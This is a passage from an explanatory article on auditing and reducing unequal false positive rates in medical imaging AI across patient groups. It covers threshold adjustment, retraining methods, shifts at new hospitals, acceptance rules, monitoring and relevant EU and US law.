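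Adjusting for a characteristic can explain a gap in false positive rates, but whether the gap is justified depends on how that characteristic relates to disease. Older women's higher risk of cancer is a reason to flag more of them, but biopsy clips are no reason to flag more women in a group with ordinary risk. Density is an intermediate case because it raises a woman's risk of cancer but also makes her scan harder to read. An auditor can check whether risk explains the gap by comparing PPVs. If the group with more false alarms also has a lower PPV, as dense-breasted women did in ARIES, extra risk does not account for all of the extra flags. Differences between scanners can also explain a gap without justifying it. In Kelly's study, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. If one ethnic group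 more often attended a clinic with the newer machine, adjusting for scanner could hide an ethnic gap that the service could and should correct.

### Why the audits disagree

Nguyen's and Brown-Mulry's teams, using different programs and thresholds, both found more false positives in older women. In ARIES, younger women had more, but those figures come from human readers, who recall many women at their first screening. The results don't necessarily conflict, because software and radiologists may make different mistakes.

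The disagreement over race is harder to resolve. In Nguyen's audit, Black women had much higher odds of a false positive than white women, and Asian women had lower odds. In Brown-Mulry's, the false positive rate was equal for Black and white women and slightly higher for Asian women. Sample size does not explain the difference, because Brown-Mulry's audit had about 70,000 healthy examinations in each of its two largest groups.

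ProFound flagged 17% of healthy women and Lunit's program flagged 7%, so their thresholds differed. But under the bell-curve model, a shift large enough to produce Nguyen's result would still give Black women a false positive rate of 10.6% at a threshold where white women's rate was 7%. Even the bottom of Nguyen's interval would imply a rate of 8.5% for Black women, and Brown-Mulry's audit could easily have detected that difference.

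The studies also differ in that Nguyen and colleagues adjusted for age and density and Brown-Mulry and colleagues did not. If the Black women at Emory were younger, their age could have hidden part of a gap. They would have to be much younger for age to hide all of it, because the false positive rate was 7% for the large group aged 50 to 75 and 5% for younger women. Woo and colleagues also used Emory data and adjusted for the same characteristics as Nguyen and colleagues. Their odds ratio for Black women was 1.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.3, which rules out a large gap in their own model but not a modest one. That interval overlaps Nguyen's. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference by race in 202 women sent for biopsy, but that sample is far too small to show whether one exists.

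The likeliest remaining explanations are differences between the programs and in how the women were chosen. Commercial interests do not clearly explain the results, since both studies had industry ties. One member of Nguyen's team worked for iCAD, which makes ProFound, and Lunit helped to fund Brown-Mulry's audit and employed some of its authors. To separate the effect of the program from that of the choice of women, researchers could run both programs on the same women, with each threshold set to flag the same share of healthy women overall, and then compare the groups.

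## Reducing a gap and counting the cost

The simplest way to equalise false positive rates is to give each group its own threshold. This needs no retraining, but it changes how much disease the model finds as well as how many false alarms it raises. Retraining can sometimes avoid part of this trade-off, though the improvement may not carry over to another hospital.

### A threshold for each group

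A developer first chooses a single false positive rate for all groups, such as 5%. The developer then scores each group's healthy scans from a separate validation set and sets that group's threshold at the score that 5% of them reach or exceed.

In the earlier example, all of group B's scores are 0.3 higher than group A's. Here we suppose that a difference between scanners causes the shift. The table shows the results for 10,000 people in each group at a prevalence of 1%.

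| Thresholds | False alarms in A | Cases found in A | False alarms in B | Cases found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 for everyone | 495 | 64 | 884 | 74 |
| B's raised to 1.945 | 495 | 64 | 495 | 64 |
| A's lowered to 1.345 | 884 | 74 | 884 | 74 |

Both corrections satisfy predictive equality and also equalise sensitivity, because the groups differ only by the shift. Raising B's threshold prevents 389 false alarms in B but misses 10 more cases there. Lowering A's threshold finds 10 more cases in A but adds 389 false alarms.

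Each correction exchanges slightly fewer than 40 false alarms for one case. Of the two, a clinic that considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer to raise B's threshold, and one that considers it 100 times as bad should prefer to lower A's. Thresholds in between are possible too. If a missed case is M times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for group A in this example is

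t = 1 + ½ ln(99/M)

where 99 is the number of healthy people for each sick one. The best threshold for group B is 0.3 higher. When M is 40, the thresholds are about 1.45 and 1.75, and the false positive rate is about 7% in both groups. A clinic may have less freedom than this if its radiologists have no time to review more flags.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is unreliable when groups are small. If a developer sets a threshold that flags 5% of 1,000 healthy scans, the true false positive rate will usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 100 healthy scans, it could be from about 2% to 10%. Gao, Hao and Zhou (2024) warn in *FairREAD* that separately fitted thresholds can be extreme and work badly on new data.

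Gao and colleagues' own method also fits a threshold for each group, choosing the one that brings sensitivity and specificity closest together within the group. This does not ensure predictive equality. In the bell-curve model, it gives a false positive rate of 16% in a group where d is 2 and 23% in a group where d is 1.5. They also choose these thresholds on the training images, where a model usually performs better than on new patients.

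### One risk threshold or several

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved what the best decision rule looks like when false positive rates must be equal. They were writing about detention before trial, but the mathematics also applies to scans. Let p be a person's risk of disease given everything the model can see, and let c be the cost of one flag, measured in cases found. Then

benefit = share of people who are sick and flagged − c × share of people who are flagged

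Flagging someone adds p − c on average. With no fairness condition, the best rule therefore flags everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of group. This is the cut-off given earlier, with c equal to 1/(1 + M).

When false positive rates must be equal, the best rule still flags the people at highest risk within each group, but the cut-off generally differs between groups. The proof works by swapping flags. Suppose a rule flags 100 people at 2% risk but leaves out people in the same group at 5% risk. Removing those 100 flags spares 98 healthy people, so the clinic can instead flag 103 of the people at 5% risk, about 98 of whom are healthy. The group's false positive rate stays the same, but the clinic finds about five cases instead of two. A swap like this improves any rule that does not use a cut-off within each group.

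The theorem assumes that risks vary continuously, so that some threshold gives exactly the required rate. Its conclusion also holds when the rates are allowed to differ by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point.

These thresholds apply to risk, whereas those in the worked example apply to scores. At the shared score threshold of 1.645, a person in group A has a 3.5% risk of disease and a person in group B has a 2.0% risk. Raising B's threshold to 1.945 makes the risk at that threshold 3.5% too. Correcting a shift that has nothing to do with disease can therefore satisfy both predictive equality and Long's demand that people at equal risk get equal treatment.

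The result is different if group B scores higher because it has more disease. With a prevalence of 1.8% in B, a score of 1.645 means a 3.5% risk in both groups. Raising B's threshold to 1.945 would flag people in B only if their risk was at least 6.2%. This would avoid 386 false alarms and miss 19 more cases, or only about 20 false alarms avoided for each additional case missed. The original gap in false positive rates is the same in both versions of the example, but closing it adds nearly twice as many missed cases in this one.

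Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of equalising false positive rates, using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold detained 32% of Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, against 14% of white ones. Equalising those rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. These percentages don't apply to scans, but a hospital could likewise estimate how many more cases it would miss if it equalised false positive rates, and how many flags would move to people at lower risk.

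The theorem still applies when a model is retrained. Wilms and Heitz (2026) showed in *Fairness vs Performance* that group-specific risk thresholds remain optimal for a wide range of fairness goals, whether developers adjust the data, the training or the final decisions. In one of their examples, a training method applied different thresholds to different groups even though it had no access to anyone's group. They also found that some fairness goals can produce rules that favour lower-risk people over higher-risk ones, which in a clinic would mean flagging the patients least likely to be sick.

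### Equalising both error rates

When a model separates sick people from healthy people less well in one group than in another, there may be no thresholds that equalise both the false positive and false negative rates across the groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to equalise them by making some decisions at random.

Their method starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on the plot. If the groups' scores differ only by a shift, their curves coincide, and setting a different threshold for each group is enough. Otherwise, one curve may lie below the other everywhere except at the ends, where the model flags nobody or everybody. Equalized odds then requires lowering the better-served group's performance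 to the lower curve.

Suppose the sick people in group B have lower scores than those in group A, so that at a false positive rate of 5% the model finds 64% of cases in group A and 44% in group B. A clinic could equalise these sensitivities by flagging everyone in group A who scores at least 2.2 and a random 3.7% of the rest of that group. Group A's false positive rate would stay at 5%, but its sensitivity would fall to 44%. The clinic would find 20 fewer cases among 10,000 people in group A, and nobody in group B would benefit.

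A model that satisfies equalized odds can perform no better than it does for its worst-served group. Hardt and colleagues see this limit as an advantage because it gives the model's owner a reason to collect better data on that group. Their argument fits a bank, which loses money when its model gets worse, better than it fits a clinic, where much of the loss falls on sick patients in group A.

Predictive equality alone rarely requires random decisions, because each group has to match only one rate. A product that scores scans from 1 to 10 might have no threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly 5%, but a clinic can accept approximate equality.

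Hardt and colleagues also proved that an audit of error rates cannot always show whether a correction is appropriate. One model might add points to everyone in a group because disease is more common there, while another might detect a real risk factor that is more common in that group. The two can produce identical statistics for scores, diagnoses and groups. Many people would object only to the first, but telling them apart requires knowing what the model detects in the scan.

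### Thresholds for each X-ray view

Some corrections do not use a patient's group. In a study of how image acquisition affects chest X-ray models, Lotter set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced a gap between racial groups in missed disease.

The same approach could work for false alarms. In the earlier illustration, differences in view alone made the false positive rate two points higher for white patients than for Hispanic patients. Setting each view's threshold to give a 20% false positive rate would remove that gap without recording patients' race, though most of the 12-point gap in MIMIC-CXR would remain.

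*Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) notes that hospitals often take AP images in emergency departments and intensive care. Raising the threshold for these images would reduce false alarms among patients there, but it would also miss more disease in people who may be least able to wait for treatment.

### Changing the training

Balancing the training data is the most familiar remedy. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020) found that chest X-ray models trained only on men performed worse on women, and models trained only on women performed worse on men. But equal numbers do not guarantee equal performance. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, 2023) distinguishes a group that the model has not learned well from one whose scans are harder to read.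 Extra examples can help the first group, but for the second the problem may be the measurement itself, as when ultrasound images of the abdomen are more distorted in obese patients.

A developer can estimate the effect of extra data before paying for all of it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a test on 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from white patients. For each finding, the test indicated whether to collect more images from both groups or concentrate on one, up to a total of 30,000. Collecting images this way reduced the racial gap in AUROC by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the finding. Reducing the AUROC gap may not do much to equalize false positive rates, since Lotfinia and colleagues found large racial gaps in those rates without significant gaps in AUROC.

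Adversarial training is meant to stop the model from using a patient's group. A second part of the network learns to predict the group, such as sex, from the features the disease model uses. Training then changes those features so that this prediction fails while the disease model still works.

A third approach adds a penalty for unequal errors. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* describes a penalty that works on each small batch of training images:

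1. Find the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score and the group whose sick patients have the lowest. The candidates include every age, sex and race group.
2. Compare the highest-scoring healthy patients in the first group with the lowest-scoring sick patients in the whole batch, and penalise the model if their scores overlap.
3. Do the reverse for the sick patients in the second group.

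The researchers compared this penalty with five existing methods on 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They measured disparity as

disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity/highest sensitivity + lowest FPR/highest FPR)

so a value of zero means equalized odds.

| Training method | Disparity by race | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.316 | – |
| Adjusting the mix of groups in each batch | 0.254 | −0.009 |
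| More weight on the group with the worst results | 0.226 | −0.008 |
| Reducing the features' information about groups | 0.222 | −0.022 |
| More weight on images the model got wrong | 0.220 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial training | 0.203 | −0.010 |
| Penalty on the worst group's errors | 0.174 | −0.007 |

Every method reduced the disparity and slightly lowered AUROC. The order of the best few is uncertain because the standard errors of the last two results are 0.054 and 0.042. The remaining disparity could be substantial. If sensitivity were equal in all groups, a value of 0.174 would mean the lowest false positive rate was 65% of the highest, for example 6.5% against 10%.

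The experiment also provides little evidence about healthy people. It included only patients with fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a partly collapsed lung, so every false positive for one condition occurred in a patient who had another. It is unknown whether the penalty would equalise false alarms in screening.

### A pneumonia model with fewer unequal false alarms

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, combined balanced batches with adversarial training in a model that detects pneumonia. Their data came from a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. They tested the model on 1,000 of these, 250 pneumonia images and 250 others for each sex, and used the same threshold for men and women.

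| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 250 without pneumonia | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |
| Cases found among 250 with pneumonia | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |

The gap in false positive rates shrank from 7.3 percentage points to 2.5, but mostly because men had eight more false alarms, while women had only four fewer. The sensitivity gap grew from 0.020 to 0.056 because nearly all the extra cases found were in men. An auditor who checked only false positives would have recorded an improvement for women and overlooked that men gained more.

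These changes involve few patients. The growth in the sensitivity gap corresponds to nine people, and the 95% interval for the new gap runs from −0.006 to 0.122. The experiment therefore illustrates the trade-off but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

Changing the threshold for women would probably have led to more missed cases than retraining did. The original model distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it less well among women (AUROC 0.837) than among men (0.882). Under the bell-curve model, raising women's threshold until their original false positive rate matched men's would have reduced the cases found among women from 200 to about 183. Retraining raised women's AUROC to 0.851, which a change of threshold cannot do.

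Haupt and colleagues also tried each remedy alone. Balanced batches reduced the AUROC gap between the sexes from 0.045 to 0.027, and adversarial training reduced it to 0.003. They conclude that adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement. However, the intervals around those two gaps extend about 0.045 either way, so 1,000 images are too few to establish a difference between the remedies. AUROC gaps also don't show which remedy made false alarm rates more equal.

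### What happens at a new hospital

A correction depends on the scores and patients of the hospital where the developer made it. Suppose a scanner at one hospital raised group B's scores by 0.3, and the developer raised B's threshold to 1.945 to prevent extra false positives. At a second hospital without that scanner, B's false positive rate would be 2.6%, compared with 5% for group A. The higher threshold would also cause the model to find only 52% of the disease in group B, compared with 64% in group A.

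Retraining has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections. Several methods, including reweighting groups and adversarial training, nearly closed the gaps in missed disease within MIMIC-CXR without much loss of AUROC. But a small gap on MIMIC-CXR did not reliably predict a small gap on the other collections. Across 16 combinations of disease label and patient characteristic, the relationship was only weakly positive in three and negative in five, where the models that looked fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on other hospitals' images.

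Models whose features held the least demographic information had smaller gaps on the new data than models chosen for having the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training gave the smallest average gap of the methods tested but did not eliminate it. These comparisons concern missed disease, so they are only indirect evidence about false alarms.

Another drawback of the corrections was that, for the "No Finding" label, models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, told MIT that hospitals should test outside models on their own patients and train on local data where they have enough.

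### Whether to make one group worse off

The randomised correction for equalized odds is a clear case of levelling down, because it harms sick people in group A and helps nobody in group B. Lowering A's threshold in the first worked example is a less clear case, because it gives healthy people in group A more false alarms but also finds 10 more cases there, which may be worth the extra false alarms. Anyone who objects to levelling down therefore has to consider both error rates.

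Sabuncu and colleagues (2025) propose that developers make a diagnostic model as accurate as possible within each group and accept the differences that remain. The best threshold depends on how accuracy is defined. If it means the share of correct results, the best threshold for group A at a prevalence of 1% is about 3.3, where the model raises almost no false alarms but finds only 10 of 100 cases. If it means the least total harm from false alarms and missed cases, the proposal leads back to a single risk threshold for everyone.

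Under positive-sum fairness, a related idea, a wider gap between groups is acceptable if the change that caused it leaves no group worse off. The table compares three possible model updates, assuming that sensitivity stays the same and the groups are equal in size.

| | FPR in A | FPR in B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 7% |
| Update 1 | 3% | 8% | 5 points | 5.5% |
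| Update 2 | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points | 5.75% |
| Update 3 | 9% | 9% | None | 9% |

Update 3 is best under strict predictive equality, although it helps nobody. Positive-sum fairness allows only update 1, since each of the others gives group A more false alarms than it has now. Update 2 is best under a third principle, which Wilms and Heitz include in their analysis, of doing the best for whichever group is worst off.

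Tan and Benos (2025), replying to Sabuncu and colleagues, argue that putting accuracy first risks oversimplifying fairness, privacy and the position of people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. An egalitarian can add that a gap between groups' error rates may do harm even if no group's rate has risen. For example, if flagged patients get the first MRI appointments, a fall in one group's error rate changes which patients have to wait.

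The claim that nobody is worse off also depends on what update 1 is compared with. Under update 1, healthy people in group B are flagged less often than they are now. But if a developer can afford only one update, choosing update 1 leaves their false positive rate two percentage points higher than update 2 would.

That is a good reason to prefer update 2, but not update 3. The egalitarian reply supports putting more effort into the group with more false alarms, and a developer can do that without adding false alarms in the other group. Petersen likewise sees no reason in principle why models could not reach equal performance by improving results for the worse-served group. To do so, a developer may need to check first that biased labels did not create the gap, and then collect different measurements as well as more data.

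### Patients whose group is unknown

Group-specific thresholds work only if the clinic knows each patient's group. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* lists race as unknown for 15.3% of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 28.2% in CheXpert. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, a British study of chest X-rays, lacked ethnicity data for 9.1% of cases.

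The clinic could treat patients with missing records as a third group. Suppose half of them belong to group A and half to group B, whose scores are 0.3 higher. A threshold of about 1.81 gives them an overall false positive rate of 5%, but the rate is 3.5% for those from group A and 6.5% for those from group B. The audit would show equal rates for all three groups but not this gap of three percentage points.

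Software could instead guess a patient's race from the scan. Wrong guesses would give some patients the wrong threshold, and patients who chose not to state their race might reasonably object.

For people of mixed ancestry, even a complete record may not settle which threshold applies. If the thresholds are 1.645 for group A and 1.945 for group B, a scan that scores 1.8 is flagged if the person is recorded as A but not if they are recorded as B, even though the scan and the person's health are the same. A clinic could use a threshold between the two, but it would need enough scans from healthy people of mixed ancestry to measure the resulting false positive rate.

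Each patient belongs to several groups at once, defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Setting a separate threshold for each combination soon leaves too few healthy scans per combination to set it accurately. Setting separate thresholds for each characteristic can produce conflicts. For example, an older woman's scan might score below the threshold for her age but above the one for her sex.

Adversarial training and penalties on unequal errors need group labels only during training, so they avoid these difficulties when the model is in use. Thresholds for each X-ray view or scanner need no group labels, which makes them a better first choice where the view or scanner causes the gap. The hospital still needs group labels for a sample of patients to tell whether any of these remedies has worked.

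## Setting limits and monitoring a system in use

A hospital should write down the error rates it will accept in each patient group before it sees a model's test results. Otherwise, its staff may be tempted to choose limits that the model happens to meet. The hospital can check the model against the same limits during use, since a new scanner or a change in the mix of patients can shift false positive rates.

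### Writing an acceptance rule

An acceptance rule needs a maximum FPR and a minimum sensitivity for every group, and a maximum FPR gap between groups. Suppose a hospital sets the maximum FPR at 7%, the minimum sensitivity at 70% and the maximum gap at two percentage points. To allow for chance, it applies each limit to the less favourable end of the 95% confidence interval. The table shows four models, each tested on 5,000 healthy people and 300 people with the disease per group.

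| Model | FPR in A | FPR in B | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 80% | 60% | Sensitivity too low in B |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 85% | 85% | FPR too high in both |
| 4 | 4% | 6% | 80% | 80% | Gap too large |

Model 2 has equal false positive rates but misses 40% of the disease cases in group B, so it would pass under a rule that set no minimum sensitivity. The interval for Model 1's gap in false positive rates is 0.1 to 1.9 points, which is just within the limit. Model 4's interval is 1.1 to 2.9 points, which extends past it.

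Model 4 also shows a weakness of gap limits. It fails the gap limit even though it raises fewer false alarms than model 1 in group A and does equally well on every other measure. The hospital should therefore apply the maximum FPR and minimum sensitivity strictly, but treat too large a gap as a reason to look for ways to lower the higher rate. If there are none, rejecting model 4 in favour of model 1 would be levelling down. The hospital might also accept a gap that comes with more disease found, as among the older women in Brown-Mulry's audit, but it should list such exceptions in advance.

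Small groups need a separate rule. With only 500 healthy people in group B, the margin of error on the gap would be about two percentage points, so a model could hardly pass even if the measured rates were identical. One option is to have radiologists keep reading every scan from that group and to repeat the test when there are enough results.

The maximum FPR also depends on how many flags the staff can review. At one of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, cases went to arbitration only when the two readers disagreed. Replacing the second reader there with the AI program raised the share of examinations needing arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other centre, where any recall decision went to arbitration, the share rose from 11.3% to 13.8%.

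### Differences and ratios

A gap limit can be a difference or a ratio, and the two can disagree when false positive rates are low.

| FPR in A | FPR in B | Difference | Ratio | Extra false alarms per 10,000 healthy people in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 11% | 1 point | 1.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.2 | 200 |

The first model fails a ratio limit of 1.25, while the third, which adds twice as many false alarms, passes. Under a difference limit of 1.5 points, the first model passes and the third fails.

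The difference between groups' false positive rates (FPRs) measures the extra burden of false alarms on a group in one round of screening, so it is usually a better basis for a limit than the ratio. But the size of the limit should depend on the overall FPR. A limit of two percentage points is reasonable when most groups have an FPR of about 5%, but when most have an FPR of 1%, it would allow one group's rate to be three times as high as the others'.

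The ratio of two groups' false positive rates can also matter more than the difference when people are screened repeatedly. If rounds are independent, rates of 1% and 2% lead to a 9.6% and an 18.3% chance of at least one false alarm over ten rounds, a gap of almost nine points. At rates of 10% and 11%, the chances are 65.1% and 68.8%, a gap of less than four points.

Ratios are imprecise when false positive rates are low. With 1,000 healthy people in each group, measured rates of 1% and 2% are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3. Ratios also depend on which measure the hospital uses. False positive rates of 1% and 2% correspond to specificities of 99% and 98%, whose ratio is only 1.01, so almost any screening model would meet a ratio limit on specificity.

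### Setting the threshold on local patients

A threshold that suits one population can produce far more false alarms in another. Schurz, Solander and colleagues measured this effect for three commercial AI programs in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025). They used 7,790 examinations of women with breast cancer and 38,509 of healthy women from three Swedish regions, and adjusted the results to match the real proportion of cancers. The study is part of VAI.B, a Swedish project that collects mammograms for testing such programs.

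The researchers used scans from one age band to set each program's threshold, so that the program found cancers at the same rate as two radiologists reading the same scans. They then applied that threshold to the full screening population, aged 40 to 74. The table shows how the results differed from those with a threshold set on the full population.

| Ages used to set the threshold | FPR, program 1 | FPR, program 2 | FPR, program 3 | Cancers found, all three |
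|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | +129.5% | +232% | +200.8% | +19% to +36% |
| 50–69 | +37% | +26.1% | +29.6% | +6% to +7% |
| 70–74 | −11.2% | −22.7% | −25.9% | −2% to −9% |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If program 2 had an FPR of 5% with the right threshold, a 232% increase would raise it to 16.6%.

All three programs were worse at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women at ages 40 to 49 than at 70 and over. This probably explains the largest increases, because a program that is worse at detecting cancer in younger women needs a low threshold to match the radiologists, and that threshold flags many healthy older women. The results are for the whole population, so they do not show how much the gap between age groups changed.

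The make of scanner mattered even more. When the researchers set the threshold on images from GE machines and applied it to images from Philips machines, the FPR rose by 442%, 62.9% and 436% in the three programs. Applying a threshold set on Philips images to GE images reduced the FPR by 78.2%, 39.2% and 70.2%, but the programs also found 13% to 33% fewer cancers.

Checking the AUROC would not reliably catch such problems. Leaving women with the densest breasts out of the calibration data barely changed the AUROC, but the resulting threshold raised the FPR by 27% to 35%.

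A hospital should set the threshold using data from its own recent patients and scanners, and check it again after any change of equipment. In Warren's study, the developer used 10,000 examinations from each centre to choose that centre's threshold, and the researchers left those women out of the test.

### From the model's flags to the final recall

If radiologists review only the flagged scans, the share of healthy people the clinic calls back is

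false recall rate = model's FPR × share of false flags that radiologists uphold

In Warren's study, readers at arbitration overruled the program in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases (74%) where it had flagged a woman without cancer. If readers overrule about the same share of these flags in every group, they reduce the gap between the groups' false positive rates in percentage points but leave the ratio of the rates unchanged. If the share differs between groups, they can remove a gap or create one, as these invented figures show.

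| | Model's FPR in A and B | False flags upheld in A and B | False recall rate in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers remove the gap | 5% and 7% | 28% and 20% | 1.4% and 1.4% |
| Readers create a gap | 6% and 6% | 20% and 35% | 1.2% and 2.1% |

Arbitration did remove a gap between Warren's two centres. Before arbitration, human readers wrongly flagged 6.4% of women without cancer at one centre and 11.2% at the other, largely because the centres worked differently. Afterwards, the rates were 3.6% and 3.4%. This compares centres rather than patient groups, so it shows only that review can have this effect.

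Readers could create a gap in false recalls by relying on earlier mammograms, which women attending for the first time do not have. Earlier mammograms may also lead readers to dismiss real cancers. Readers overruled correct flags for 93 women with cancer, and earlier images were available for 75.3% of these women, compared with 50.5% of all the cases that went to arbitration with the program. A hospital should therefore compare both false recalls and overruled cancers between groups.

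### What to record

To find out whether a gap comes from the model, the readers or the equipment, a hospital needs a record of each step.

| Record for every examination | Use |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and ethnicity, including whether any are missing | Comparing groups |
| Scanner, software versions and threshold | Tracing a sudden change |
| Score, flag and marked area, or the reason for having no result | Measuring the model's errors |
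| Each reader's decision and the final recall decision | Measuring what readers add or remove |
| Test results, later cancers and date of last follow-up | Deciding who was healthy |

The marked area matters because a model can correctly flag a woman with cancer on the basis of the wrong part of the scan. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was for 84 of the 93 women whose correct flags readers overruled. In 36 of those 84, the program had marked the wrong place.

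Examinations that the program cannot process matter too. In that study, they made up 8.7% of the women's examinations, for reasons such as breast implants or having more or fewer than the usual four images. The women affected were similar to the others in age and ethnicity, but elsewhere the program might be unable to process one group's examinations more often.

These records become complete at different times. The hospital knows the flags on the day of the scan and the results of most recalls within weeks, but it needs years of follow-up to confirm that an unflagged woman was healthy. The provisional FPR is usually close to the final one, because missed cancers barely change it, but the provisional sensitivity can be far too high. Suppose the model flags 80 of 100 women with cancer, and radiologists read only the flagged scans and uphold 60 of those 80 flags. At first, those 60 would be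 the only known cases, so the provisional sensitivity would be 100% instead of the true 80%.

Measured sensitivity depends heavily on the length of follow-up. Schurz and colleagues calculated the sensitivity of the same radiologists' readings as 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24 months, 54% with 36 months and 33% with 48 months. Sensitivity fell because longer follow-up adds cancers that were harder or impossible to see at screening. A minimum sensitivity of 70% is therefore ambiguous unless the acceptance rule also specifies the follow-up period.

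While a hospital waits, it can monitor the share of each group that the model flags. In screening, most flags are false, so a sudden rise usually means more false alarms. If the model normally flags 5.75% of a group and 500 of its members attend each month, chance will rarely push the monthly share above 8.9%. For a group with 100 attenders a month, that threshold is 12.7%, so the hospital should also check totals over longer periods. It should decide in advance who investigates a warning and who can suspend the software.

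### What the law requires

None of the main EU or US rules on medical AI requires a particular error rate to be equal between groups. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification. Developers of such systems must check their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and must include the system's performance for specific groups in its instructions where appropriate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, so a hospital should check which currently apply. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, but no particular fairness criterion. Neither law settles whether thresholds may differ by race or sex, which also depends on equality law.

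In the United States, the FDA regulates the devices themselves. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance by subgroup, including by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance did not set a maximum gap in performance between subgroups.

A separate American rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers how hospitals use such tools. It implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and forbids health providers that receive funding from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". If a tool uses any of these characteristics as an input, the provider must also make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination.

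The department's civil rights office explained in its letter *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) that the rule covers tools for screening and diagnosis but does not prescribe specific steps. The office suggested auditing tools in real use and having staff who can override them. It withdrew some of its guidance in January 2026 (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2026), so hospitals should check the letter's status before relying on it.

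The rule on decision tools survived a court challenge to other parts of the regulation. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions to the extent that they covered gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

In July 2026, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" (unequal effects without intent to discriminate) under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. The Department of Justice (2025) had already amended its own Title VI rules. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change applies only to Title VI. But section 1557 refers to Title VI, so it is now unclear whether an unintended racial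 gap in false positive rates could still violate the rule on decision tools.

Setting different thresholds by race probably carries more legal risk than leaving such a gap. It makes race an input, which the civil rights office described in its letter as more suspect than age. Its example was a kidney function equation that gave different results for Black patients and led to fewer specialist referrals. A higher threshold for one racial group could likewise deny its members a follow-up test that others with the same score would get. The civil rights director at HHS also said the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic", and HHS removed a Title VI provision that had let providers give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups.

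The 2024 regulation forbids treating people differently by sex in a way that causes more than minimal harm, and a cancer missed because of a higher threshold for women would surely count as harm. The regulation also allows providers to withhold a service that is not clinically appropriate for a particular patient. A hospital could therefore defend a sex-specific threshold more easily if the threshold corrects a measured error in the scores than if its only purpose is to make two rates match. Thresholds for each scanner or X-ray view raise fewer legal difficulties because they do not use a patient's race or sex.
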